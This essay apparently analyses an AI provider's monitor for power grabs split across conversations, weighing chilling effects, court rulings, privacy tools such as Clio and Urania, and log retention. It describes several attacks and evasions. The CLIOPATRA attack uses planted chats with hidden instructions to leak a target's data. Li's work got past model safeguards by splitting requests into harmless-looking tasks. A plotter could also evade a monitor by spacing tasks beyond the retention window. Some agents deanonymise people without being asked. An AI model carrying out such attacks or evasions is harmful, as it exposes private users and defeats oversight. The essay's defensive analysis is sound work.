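A volunteer also gains little from any one request. Suppose an AI-written letter saves her an hour, but she would lose a year's work, about 2,000 hours, if she were exposed as an organiser. She should write the letter herself if she thinks the chance of exposure is above 1 in 2,000. She doesn't know the real chance, so her decision depends on her guess. The aide runs a similar risk but has much more to gain, because he or she could keep a president in power. The monitor might therefore deter many volunteers before it deters the aide.

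Monitoring is meant to deter some behavior. In *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, Stevens, Fussey and colleagues (2023) distinguish benign chilling effects, which discourage unlawful acts, from those that discourage democratic activity. They add that people may change what they say just to avoid the state's attention, even if they don't expect punishment. Even a provider that promised never to punish lawful users would therefore deter some of them.

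### Why organising is more exposed than opinion

A person can form an opinion alone and usually wants opponents to hear it, but organising requires lists of people, plans that lose their value if a rival sees them early, and trust between people who may barely know each other.

An organiser who pastes a volunteer roster into a chatbot puts everyone on it at risk. She might hold back for their sake even if she has no fear for herself. A few withdrawals can also stop a shared project. If a task needs five people and monitoring gives each a one in ten chance of dropping out, the chance that all five take part is only 59 per cent, assuming they decide independently.

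Research on activists fits this account. Stevens and colleagues summarise a 2008 study in which Starr and others examined more than 70 US organisations that had experienced or feared surveillance. Members worried about infiltrators and trusted each other less. The groups had trouble finding money and places to meet, new people stayed away, and some groups avoided contentious issues.

### Reading and searching after the 2013 disclosures

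In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Nearly two years later, 87 per cent of Americans said they had heard about the government's surveillance programmes, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015). Because so many people learned of the surveillance at about the same time, researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after the revelations.

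Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, reports that Marthews and Tucker found a fall of about 5 per cent in searches for sensitive terms.

It is less clear which countries that result applies to. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, describes the first version of the study as showing a small change in the United States and none in other countries. The 2015 version of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* reports that, across countries, people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

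Penney's own study covers 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, which match a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles had more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted this model to the monthly totals:

views = starting level + *a* × month + *b* × after + *c* × months since June 2013 + error

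"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. So *a* is the earlier trend, *b* is the sudden change in June 2013, and *c* is the change in the trend afterwards.

Penney excluded the article on Hamas from the analysis because two wars in Gaza had caused huge spikes in its views. Views of the other 47 articles dropped suddenly by about 24 per cent. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month and then began to fall by about 26,000 a month. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15 per cent in June 2013, so surveillance might account for only the remaining 9 or 10 percentage points.

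Penney also compared the 30 articles that raters considered most sensitive with 23 articles on domestic security, such as those on government agencies. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent and views of the others by 19 per cent. After Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the last, the falls were 25 and 7 per cent. Views of the sensitive articles therefore fell by 7 or 18 percentage points more, depending on whether this correction is made.

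Penney later repeated this analysis as an expert for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in a lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department paid a statistician to criticise it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, raised several objections:

- The Boston Marathon bombing happened in April 2013. Views of the article on jihad more than doubled between April and May and soon fell back, which the model could mistake for a response to the disclosures.
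- People read these articles less in summer. Six of the 15 months after the disclosures were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before.
- The model also finds a significant reversal if it starts the change in April or May, before Snowden revealed anything.
- Only two of the 48 articles had their highest month in May 2013. Thirty-five peaked earlier and 11 peaked later.
- By 2015, average views were back near their earlier peak.

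The count of peaks is a weak objection, because an article can peak in 2012 after a news event and still lose readers in June 2013. In a reply, the *Second Penney Declaration*, Penney also objects that Salzberg relied on looking at graphs, which can mislead, when formal tests were available. The objection about starting dates is stronger, because it suggests that the model can't separate the effect of the disclosures from the effects of other events that spring.

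The recovery is also ambiguous, because news events can hide a chilling effect as well as produce what looks like one. Salzberg's later data include a peak around the Paris attacks of November 2015, and a new wave of attacks could have brought readers back even if some people were still nervous.

These studies make it plausible that monitoring modestly reduces reading and searching on sensitive topics, but the size and duration of the drop are uncertain. They also don't show that anyone gave up political work. Penney couldn't tell whether people who avoided a Wikipedia article read the same facts elsewhere, which would have taken little effort.

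### Speaking up and organising

Stoycheff, a communication researcher, tested whether reminders of surveillance affect what people say. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, 255 participants saw a fictional Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq. Most participants supported or tolerated surveillance. When these participants knew the government might be watching, they spoke out more if they thought most others agreed with them, and less if they thought they were in the minority.

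If that pattern holds outside an experiment, surveillance makes the minority quieter and the majority louder, and both effects would hurt an opposition that people believe is losing. But an invented post carries no real risk, and Stevens and colleagues question how well such experiments represent ordinary life. Asking people directly can also mislead, because people often misjudge what they would do. When Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of the 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring them, the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly towards "unlikely".

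Evidence about organising comes mostly from interviews. Stevens and colleagues spoke to 11 human rights defenders, opposition politicians, civil society leaders and media workers in Zimbabwe whom the state had watched, and to one state security agent. Informers had joined private WhatsApp groups, and the police used screenshots from such groups to arrest people. One activist discovered that her partner was an agent.

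The interviewees changed how they worked. One said activists had replaced large demonstrations with small ones among trusted friends, because "surveillance makes you trust no one". After the state abducted and tortured another interviewee, companies and other campaign groups stopped working with that person's organisation. But people also adapted, and one activist said about a third of their tweets came from others who were afraid to post the material themselves.

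The sample is small, and it may be missing the most frightened activists, because several people refused to take part or never answered. In Zimbabwe, the interviewees feared abduction and torture as well as surveillance, so we can't infer from their accounts what effect a provider's monitor would have in a country with independent courts. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of research to Uganda.

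They do show how a government can deliberately use the fear of monitoring. One interviewee went to a police station to give notice of a meeting, and officers questioned her about her social media posts instead. Zimbabwe's information minister said publicly that a "cyber-team" constantly watched social media. A president could similarly hint at access to a provider's flags, and the coalition would have no way to check.

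None of these studies measured what people, and organisers in particular, withhold from an AI chatbot. The effect could be larger than it was for Wikipedia, since a prompt may contain a plan or a colleague's name. It could also be smaller at first, because a chatbot feels private. Police arrested one Zimbabwean interviewee's uncle for sharing a mock prayer about the former president in a WhatsApp group. The uncle would never have shared it in a pub, but he thought he was among friends. If AI users feel equally safe, they may withhold little when a provider launches a monitor but much more after the first arrest.

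### Whether people would simply carry on or switch tools

A supporter of monitoring could say that most people will ignore it. Surveys in Germany after Snowden's disclosures found more distrust of how governments and companies handle data, but only a minority of internet users said they had changed how they managed their own data. Chatbots have also become very popular, even though providers can read most of what people type. Penney cites researchers who think people have grown used to surveillance, and others who expect any chilling effect to fade.

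Committed activists may also be hard to stop. Stevens and colleagues describe a study by Stephens Griffin of British activists whom undercover police had targeted. Stephens Griffin prefers the word "derailing" to "chilling" because the activists lost opportunities and changed their priorities but didn't give up.

This is probably right about the average user, but a campaign depends on a small number of unusual users. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million accounts in the earlier example belong to organisers, and half of those organisers stop using the AI system. If they had used it as much as everyone else, political use would fall by only 0.05 per cent, but half the opposition's organisers would be working without the system's help.

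The organisers might switch to another provider or run a model on their own computers. Switching works only if nearly everyone does it, because one volunteer who pastes the roster into the old system exposes the rest. It is also a greater burden than avoiding a Wikipedia article. A model run on a campaign's own computers is usually less capable than the best commercial ones, and somebody has to maintain it.

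Elections have deadlines, so a slower tool can matter a great deal. Suppose the coalition has ten working days to challenge results. Its lawyers can prepare one challenge a day with the best AI system but need two days for each with the replacement, so they can file only five challenges instead of ten. The aide can keep using the best system under a government contract with zero data retention. A monitor meant to prevent a power grab would have given the president's side an advantage in the dispute, even if nobody misused a record.

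### How US courts treat the harm

US courts have protected people from a chilling effect when a government demanded a particular list and the people on it could point to real reprisals. They have been much less willing to act when people said only that they were afraid.

In 1956, Alabama sued to stop the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from operating in the state. A state court ordered the organisation to hand over the names of its members, and fined it $100,000 when it refused. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NAACP. The organisation had shown that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The justices concluded that disclosing the names would probably lead members to leave or deter others from joining, and so would violate members' freedom of association.

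*Laird v. Tatum* (1972) concerned a US Army system for gathering information on civilians' political activity. The people who sued argued that the system's existence alone discouraged them from exercising their rights. The Supreme Court rejected the claim 5–4, ruling that "allegations of a subjective 'chill'" could not replace evidence of a specific harm or a threat of one.

The Court relied on *Laird* in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), when it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance. The plaintiffs had spent money to avoid surveillance they couldn't prove was happening to them, and the Court called that injury self-inflicted. It could presumably say the same about a coalition that moved to a weaker AI system as a precaution.

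Penney argues that data such as the Wikipedia figures could answer the courts' objection, because they record what people did instead of what they feared. The Wikimedia Foundation and the Justice Department therefore argued closely over the 48 articles. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the surveillance was lawful. According to Stevens and colleagues, the European Court of Human Rights has done little more with the idea and still assesses surveillance mainly as a question of privacy.

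If a prosecutor demanded a provider's list of linked accounts, the coalition could invoke *NAACP v. Alabama* and cite some history, including COINTELPRO. But the NAACP could refuse to hand over its membership list because it held the list itself. The coalition's list would be held by the provider, so the coalition could object only if it learned of the demand in time.

Volunteers who stopped using the AI system would have a weaker case. They would face the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Laird*, and the First Amendment generally restricts the government, not a company that monitors users by choice. Courts are therefore unlikely to make a provider find out whom its monitor deters.

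### What a provider could measure

Unlike Penney, a provider can choose the launch date and launch in some places before others. If it picked the first places at random, the rest could serve as a comparison group until monitoring began there too. News of the monitoring would still spread, so people in the comparison group might also hold back, which would make the monitor's effect look smaller than it was.

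The provider should collect at least a year of figures before announcing the monitor, to allow for seasonal changes, and should compare similar points in the election calendar. It could then fit Penney's model, using the announcement date in place of June 2013. The announcement date matters more than the date the software starts running, because people can't react to monitoring they don't know about. A leak or a first arrest would need its own date in the model.

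| What to measure | What it could reveal | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about election law, count deadlines and volunteer rosters, compared with requests on neutral subjects | Whether people give up lawful political work | An election or court ruling could change demand far more than the monitor does |
| How often users delete chats or choose settings that store less | Whether people stay but hold back | A redesign of the app could have the same effect |
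| How many campaign groups, unions and election observers close their accounts | Whether organisers leave together | They may have found a cheaper or better system |
| Anonymous surveys of opposition and governing-party staff, including people who left | Which side has given up more, and what it uses instead | Some people may exaggerate, and the most frightened may not answer |

The surveys are probably the most important part, since a provider can't learn from its own data what people do after they leave. Outside researchers should run them, because an organiser who fears the provider is unlikely to confide in it. The surveys should also start before the announcement, so that people don't have to recall how they used to work. Comparing the fall on the two sides matters as much as measuring the total, because a 5 per cent fall spread across every party would be less worrying for a democracy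 than the same fall concentrated among the president's opponents.

Measuring deterrence is itself risky, because the provider has to identify political requests to count them. If it stored the result for each account, it would build the list that organisers fear. It could instead classify a random sample of conversations, keep only the totals and discard any total small enough to point to a single local group. That would make the figures less precise, and if the sample included few organisers, the provider might be unable to tell a harmless monitor from one that had driven half the organisers away.

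Before launching the monitor, the provider should decide how large a fall in the use of its AI for lawful opposition it would accept, and estimate how large a fall its methods could detect. If it can't detect the fall it considers unacceptable, it would learn very little from a result of "no significant change". It should also publish in advance what result would make it switch the monitor off, because afterwards it could always attribute a fall to the timing of elections.

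## Deciding what to keep and for how long

A provider that wants to count political requests can keep the totals and delete the rest. The monitor might also be able to detect a power grab from summaries, statistics or scores, in which case the provider would have no large store of conversations for a government to demand. Several systems work this way, though their designers mostly built them to study how people use AI.

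### Summaries of groups in place of conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in millions of conversations without anyone reading them. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
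3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Clio shows an analyst only the titles, summaries and counts. It sorted almost 20,000 invented conversations into the right categories 94 per cent of the time, and an audit using 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. The audit counted anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees, as private. Processing 100,000 conversations cost less than $50.

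The third step is a problem for a political monitor because it hides small groups. If the minimum is 50 accounts, a recount team of 12 volunteers would be left out of the results, as Clio's designers intended, but so would 12 officials planning to ignore the vote count. If the officials' requests resembled other people's, they would be grouped into a large cluster such as "Explain emergency powers" and would only add 12 to its number of accounts. Lowering the minimum to five accounts would expose both groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences could be severe.

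Anthropic therefore switches these protections off when it looks for misuse. In safety runs, Clio has no minimum cluster size and no final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. One such run found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. So Clio can detect misuse spread across accounts, but only with these protections off.

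Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, ran Clio on them, and had staff review the clusters for unexpected threats. Although the search was for threats to the election, most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. These weren't false positives, because Anthropic's rules banned this use at the time.

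Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and outside researchers have begun to use it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes studies by three research groups, each drawing on about 250,000 conversations. Every study takes a new random sample, which protects users but would make it hard to connect the conversations in a plot. If a sample included one conversation in a hundred, the chance that it included at least two of a plotter's six conversations would be about 1 in 700. A monitor for power grabs split across conversations would have to follow users over time, and Anthropic would reconsider its privacy analysis if it ever let researchers do that.

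The appendix also warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however trivial. Monitoring that required an account of how each conversation might help someone seize power would presumably produce one even for a civics lesson. Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit way to answer "nothing notable".

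Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. This change should make the research data safer, but it should also make small groups even harder to see.

Minimum cluster sizes can fail against an attacker who adds their own conversations. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack in which someone who knows a few facts about a person writes chats that resemble that person's and submits enough copies to push the cluster over the minimum. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions that make the summary repeat the target's details. On a local copy of Clio filled with invented medical chats, the attack recovered the target's illness in up to 65 per cent of cases, and its confident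 answers were almost never wrong.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider doesn't know when a study will take its sample or what questions it will cover. *CLIOPATRA* counters that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. A political monitor would run all the time, so an attacker wouldn't need to guess the dates. They would still need to see its summaries, which the aide's side might obtain with a subpoena.

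### Adding noise

*CLIOPATRA* concludes that only a formal guarantee would be enough. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system like Clio that has one, using *differential privacy*. This is a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the results. Let *x* and *x′* be two collections of conversations that differ by a single conversation, *M* the system that produces the summaries, and *E* any set of possible results. Then:

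Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) is in *E*] + δ

When ε is small, the results are almost equally likely with or without the extra conversation. δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Urania meets this limit by adding random noise when it places the clusters, counts their members, and counts the keywords in each one. It skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. Each conversation can contribute only a few keywords, such as five, from a fixed list, and the model that writes the summaries receives only the most common keywords. Urania never reveals which conversation belongs to which cluster, so a reviewer cannot trace a result to an account.

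The conflict between hiding individuals and finding plotters can be calculated exactly. The limit above covers one conversation. For *k* conversations, leaving δ aside, the factor rises to e^(*k*ε). Suppose a provider sets ε at 0.02 to give reasonable protection to a volunteer who has had 50 conversations.

- For the volunteer's 50 conversations, the factor is e^(50 × 0.02) = e^1 = 2.7
- For a plot of six conversations, it is e^(6 × 0.02) = e^0.12 = 1.13

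The plot could make any given report at most 13 per cent more likely, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from the report about whether the plot existed. A more capable model couldn't extract more from it. A provider could choose a larger ε, but that would weaken the volunteer's protection much faster than the plot's.

Differential privacy therefore works well for measuring how many people have stopped asking about election law, but not for finding six conversations among millions.

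### Keeping a score and deleting the text

A simpler approach is to score each conversation as it ends, delete the text and keep the score. This can work when a single conversation is alarming enough on its own, such as one about how to build a bomb. When a power grab is split across many conversations, each one gets a low score. Six conversations that score 0.1 each add up to 0.6 whether they come from the aide or an election lawyer, and the total doesn't show whether the six requests fit together.

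The provider could store a subject with each score, such as "emergency powers" or "list of election officials". That might reveal the pattern, but the file would expose as much as Magnet's inventory. Deleting the text protects privacy less when the records derived from it are more useful to the monitor.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* similarly concludes that scoring each interaction and immediately discarding it isn't enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse.

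Keeping a label after deleting the conversation it describes can also leave a mistake uncorrected. If the monitor records that a lawyer asked for "grounds to delay certification", only the conversation could show that she was preparing to oppose a delay.

In 2024, Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?* applied the seven-year period for scores to all products, but it now applies that period only to flagged chats. A political monitor should go further and delete every score and label no later than it deletes the text they came from.

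### Conversations the provider cannot read

Confidential processing avoids storing readable text. Before sending the user's request, the device gets cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. If the proof matches software that the company has published for inspection, the device encrypts the request so that only the server's protected hardware can decrypt it. That hardware runs the AI system and sends back an encrypted answer.

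Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports that Meta also promises not to save conversations in the WhatsApp mode it launched in May 2026, and that messages there disappear by default. WhatsApp can still see that someone opened the private mode, though not what they asked, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026).

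A classifier inside the hardware could still block an open request to plan a coup. But with no saved history, it couldn't compare a new request with earlier ones, so it would miss a power grab split across several requests.

A provider could instead design the hardware to keep an encrypted history, compare a user's sessions and release only an alert. OpenAI is developing a similar system for business customers. With enough history, such a monitor could detect a power grab split across sessions just as well as a monitor that stores readable text.

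It would also make as many mistakes. In the earlier example, it would have the benefit of keeping the conversations of almost 10 million people unreadable, but would still name about 10,000 innocent accounts as possible plotters. A government could demand that list without breaking any encryption. The protection also depends on who holds the keys and who can change the software, which the next section covers.

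### Removing names

*AgentDoxx* (2026) describes removing names and other direct identifiers as standard practice before publishing large collections of text. A provider could also remove them from its logs and keep the rest of the text, which would contain everything needed for monitoring. But several experiments in 2026 suggest that the logs would still identify many people.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined interviews that Anthropic had published about how scientists use AI. With only a few prompts to ordinary AI models that could search the web, Li linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, and in some cases to one particular person. The models had safeguards against such requests, but Li found that an attacker could get past them by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks, much as someone would in a fragmented power grab. But in a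 larger test that Lermen and colleagues ran on the same collection, most of the scientists remained anonymous.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents Netflix users' film ratings with the names removed. Given the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2 per cent of the users, while an older matching method identified 56 per cent. The agents also identified people from redacted conversations with AI systems. In a separate test, agents doing an ordinary task sometimes linked records to a person without being asked.

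People may be easier to identify from political conversations than from most others. An organiser's chats might mention a district, a candidate and the date of a meeting, and a reader could then find the organiser's name in local news reports. The aide's side wouldn't need to identify everyone, because a few organisers could lead it to the rest. Removing names is worthwhile because it stops a curious employee from recognising a neighbour at a glance, but a provider should protect the remaining text as if the names were still there.

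### How long the log would have to be

None of these methods reveals a fragmented power grab while also protecting a small group of honest organisers. A provider that still wants the monitor will have to keep some readable or traceable history and decide how much.

Suppose the aide gives an AI system six related tasks, one every 36 days from day 0 to day 180. The monitor can compare only the tasks that are in the log at the same time.

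| Retention period | Most tasks in the log at once | Amount of everyone's activity stored, compared with 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | The same |
| 90 days | 3 | 3 times |
| 181 days | 6 | About 6 times |
| One year | 6 | About 12 times |

A 30-day log never contains more than one of the six tasks, so the monitor would see six unconnected requests. A six-month log would contain all six. Keeping the log for a full year would help only with a slower plot, and the provider can't know in advance how slow a plot will be.

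The monitor may not need all six tasks. If three related tasks were enough to raise a flag, the provider could keep a 90-day log, which would hold about a quarter of the data in a one-year log. But more flags would be wrong, because more honest people happen to do three of the listed tasks than all six. The provider could simulate plots that move at different speeds and choose the shortest retention period that lets the monitor catch an acceptable share of them.

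Someone who knows the retention period can wait for it to pass between tasks. To keep any two of six tasks from appearing in the log together, the aide would need about five months with a 30-day log, 15 months with a 90-day log and five years with a one-year log. Few people planning to overturn an election have five years, which is a good argument for long retention, because the log would make a careful plotter too slow even if the monitor never caught anyone. But the aide could avoid the wait by using several providers, or a colleague's account that the monitor hadn't linked to the aide.

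There is also an argument for a short log. Someone facing an election deadline may do much of the work in the last few weeks, so even a 30-day log could contain several of their tasks. A short log would also expose less if a hostile government seized it. On the day after the vote, a 30-day log would reveal the coalition's work from the final month, while a one-year log would also reveal the earlier strategy discussions, the recruitment of volunteers and the names of people who had since left.

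### What providers keep now

The retention periods below come from the companies' own pages. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers personal accounts, and its terms are similar for business products that save chats. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* covers its most capable models. OpenAI publishes terms for its API, which lets developers connect their own software to its models.

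| Service | Ordinary conversations | Conversations the user deletes | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal accounts | In the user's history until deleted. If the user allows training, up to 5 years in de-identified form | Gone from storage within 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Claude, business products with saved chats | In the product until deleted, or as the customer's own policy sets | Gone from storage within 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
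| Claude's most capable models, for zero-retention customers without an exemption | 30 days | No separate period | Can be longer than 30 days |
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs. Some features store content until the customer deletes it | Depends on the feature | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to prevent harm |
| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | Not stored, with some exceptions | Usually nothing to delete | Images that may show child abuse are kept for review |

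The leading consumer chatbots had comparable rules in 2025. OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. Google deleted Gemini conversations after 18 months by default, except those that human reviewers had seen.

Providers commonly keep data for abuse monitoring for thirty days, which would be too short to connect any two of the aide's tasks. The chat history in a personal account often goes back much further, because it stays until the user deletes it. A provider that changed its rules on how it uses those histories could search years of political work without storing anything new.

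These rules expose careless people more than careful ones. An aide with something to hide can delete each conversation, and the text will normally be gone within a month. But a volunteer who has done nothing wrong has no reason to delete anything, and may have three years of conversations in the account when a demand arrives. Providers could reduce this difference by automatically deleting old conversations unless the user chooses to keep them.

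### When a court stops the deletion

A court can order a provider to keep data beyond its stated retention period. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would normally delete, including output from conversations that users had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. Until OpenAI's duty to keep new material ended on 26 September, most users who deleted a conversation removed it only from their own view. After that date, OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

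The newspapers then asked for the conversations themselves. OpenAI had drawn a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In November 2025, Wang ordered the company to hand over the whole sample. She found that OpenAI had not explained how doing so would put users' privacy at risk, since a court order restricted what the other side could do with the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

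OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang rejected that offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections that Stein considered adequate: the limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details and the restrictions on use. But in March 2026, Wang raised the total to 108 million by ordering OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The experiments on re-identification also suggest that removing identifying details is a weaker protection than it appears. Users therefore depend heavily on the other side's lawyers to obey the restrictions.

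Deleting data can also get a provider into legal trouble. In July 2026, the newspapers accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing search tools, and asked the court to punish it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A provider that wants short retention should therefore adopt it well before any dispute and apply it automatically to everyone. Shortening the period a week before a contested election might look like destroying evidence.

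A disputed election could produce a similar order. Either side might sue a provider, claim that the provider's system had helped the other side cheat, and ask a judge to stop all deletion. If the case lasted five months, a 30-day log would grow to six months while the coalition's work was most sensitive. The copyright case has lasted much longer. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes the two sides as still waiting for a major ruling in November 2026.

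OpenAI's rules help protect users when someone wants a particular opponent's data. OpenAI (2026) asks for details that identify the account, notifies the user where the law allows, and may object if the person asking hasn't first tried to get the data directly from the opponent. The rules help much less when the provider itself is being sued and the demand covers millions of people unconnected to the case.

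A preservation order can't recover text that the provider has already erased or labels that it never created. Recording less therefore protects users more reliably than promising to delete records later.

### What European law allows

In Europe, the main legal disputes have been about governments forcing companies to keep data. A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. Governments wanted the records to investigate serious crime.

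The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. But the directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime, and made no exception for people bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers. It also set no clear limits on which officials could see the records, did not require a court or independent body to approve access first, and gave no objective basis for deciding how long to keep the records within the two-year limit. The court added that people might feel constantly watched, which is close to a chilling effect.

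Several governments kept their own national laws, and the court has since worked out what those laws may do.

| Ruling | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) | A country can't require general retention of everyone's communications records to fight crime. It can require targeted retention for serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | A country can order general retention for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the order |
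| *SpaceNet* (2022) | Germany's general retention law was unlawful, although it kept location data for only four weeks and most other records for ten |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | A country can require general retention of IP addresses even for ordinary crimes, if companies store them so separately that nobody can build a detailed picture of a person's life |

A law that made AI providers keep everyone's conversations for a year, in case someone was planning a coup, would probably fail under these rulings. *SpaceNet* shows that a short retention period doesn't make a rule that covers everybody lawful. AI conversations are also more revealing than the records in those cases. In 2014, the court found that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact, partly because companies did not have to keep the content of messages.

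A government could try to use the exception for national security. The court defines national security to include preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional or political structures, and a power grab fits that description well. But in the example, the president's own government would decide that such a threat existed and order the retention. The coalition would then have to rely on the body reviewing the order to notice that the threat came from the president's office.

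These rulings restrict what governments can demand. A provider that chooses to keep conversations falls instead under the EU's general data protection law, which forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The provider would have to explain why it needs to keep a year of everyone's political work to find the extremely rare users attempting a power grab, and the error rates in the earlier example would make that difficult.

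The court has also approved a narrower measure, often called a *quick freeze*. Authorities investigating a serious crime or a threat to national security can order a company to preserve existing records that might help, subject to review by a court. The order can cover people connected with the case as well as the suspects. An AI provider could combine this with a 30-day log, so that most conversations were deleted on schedule but a judge could stop the deletion for particular accounts. If a colleague reported the aide after the second task, the log would still hold that task and would keep the remaining four. If nobody suspected the aide, each of the six would be deleted after 30 days.

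## Choosing who holds the records

A judge can freeze the aide's account only if somebody still has the records. Whoever holds the records and controls access to them is their *custodian*. The provider is the obvious choice, but the custodian could also be a government agency, an independent body, or the users themselves. Several bodies could also hold the records jointly, so that none could open them alone.

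Any choice of custodian carries four risks. A government may compel the custodian to hand over the records, the custodian may use them for its own benefit, thieves may steal them, and the people the monitoring is meant to catch may gain control of the custodian. The United States faced a similar choice over phone records. It first kept them in a government database and later left them with the phone companies.

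### What the NSA held

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. From 2006, it did so under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Certain phone companies had to send the agency nearly all their new call records every day. Each record contained the two phone numbers and the time and length of the call, but not the callers' names or anything they said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

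Analysts started from a number that they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They retrieved every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, and could go one step further. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) shows how quickly such a search grows if each number has 75 contacts:

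- First step: 75 numbers
- Second step: 75 × 75 = 5,625
- Third step: 5,625 × 75 = about 422,000

The board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism measures, noted that the vast majority of these people would have no connection with terrorism. Search results also went into a second database, which analysts could search without new grounds for suspicion. The court set no time limit on that database and did not require a log of searches. The board estimated that the database could gain the complete calling records of 1.5 million people in a year. A political monitor would have the same weakness if strict rules covered the conversations but not the links and scores derived from them.

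The programme produced little. President Obama appointed a review group after the Snowden disclosures, and its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), found that the NSA had started searches from 288 phone numbers in 2012 and sent the FBI 12 tips. The group concluded that the information was not essential to preventing attacks. The board, which also saw classified files, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

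The programme's defenders said it also saved investigators time by showing when a foreign plot had no American connection. The board accepted this but doubted that it justified collecting everyone's records. Clarke and his colleagues were also sceptical, because the NSA had only part of the records of a few companies and could easily miss a connection.

Neither group found that officials had used the records against political opponents. The failures they described were accidental. For two and a half years, the NSA compared incoming records with an "alert list" on which almost 90 per cent of the numbers did not meet the required standard of suspicion. When the court found out in 2009, the agency's director conceded that nobody had understood the whole system.

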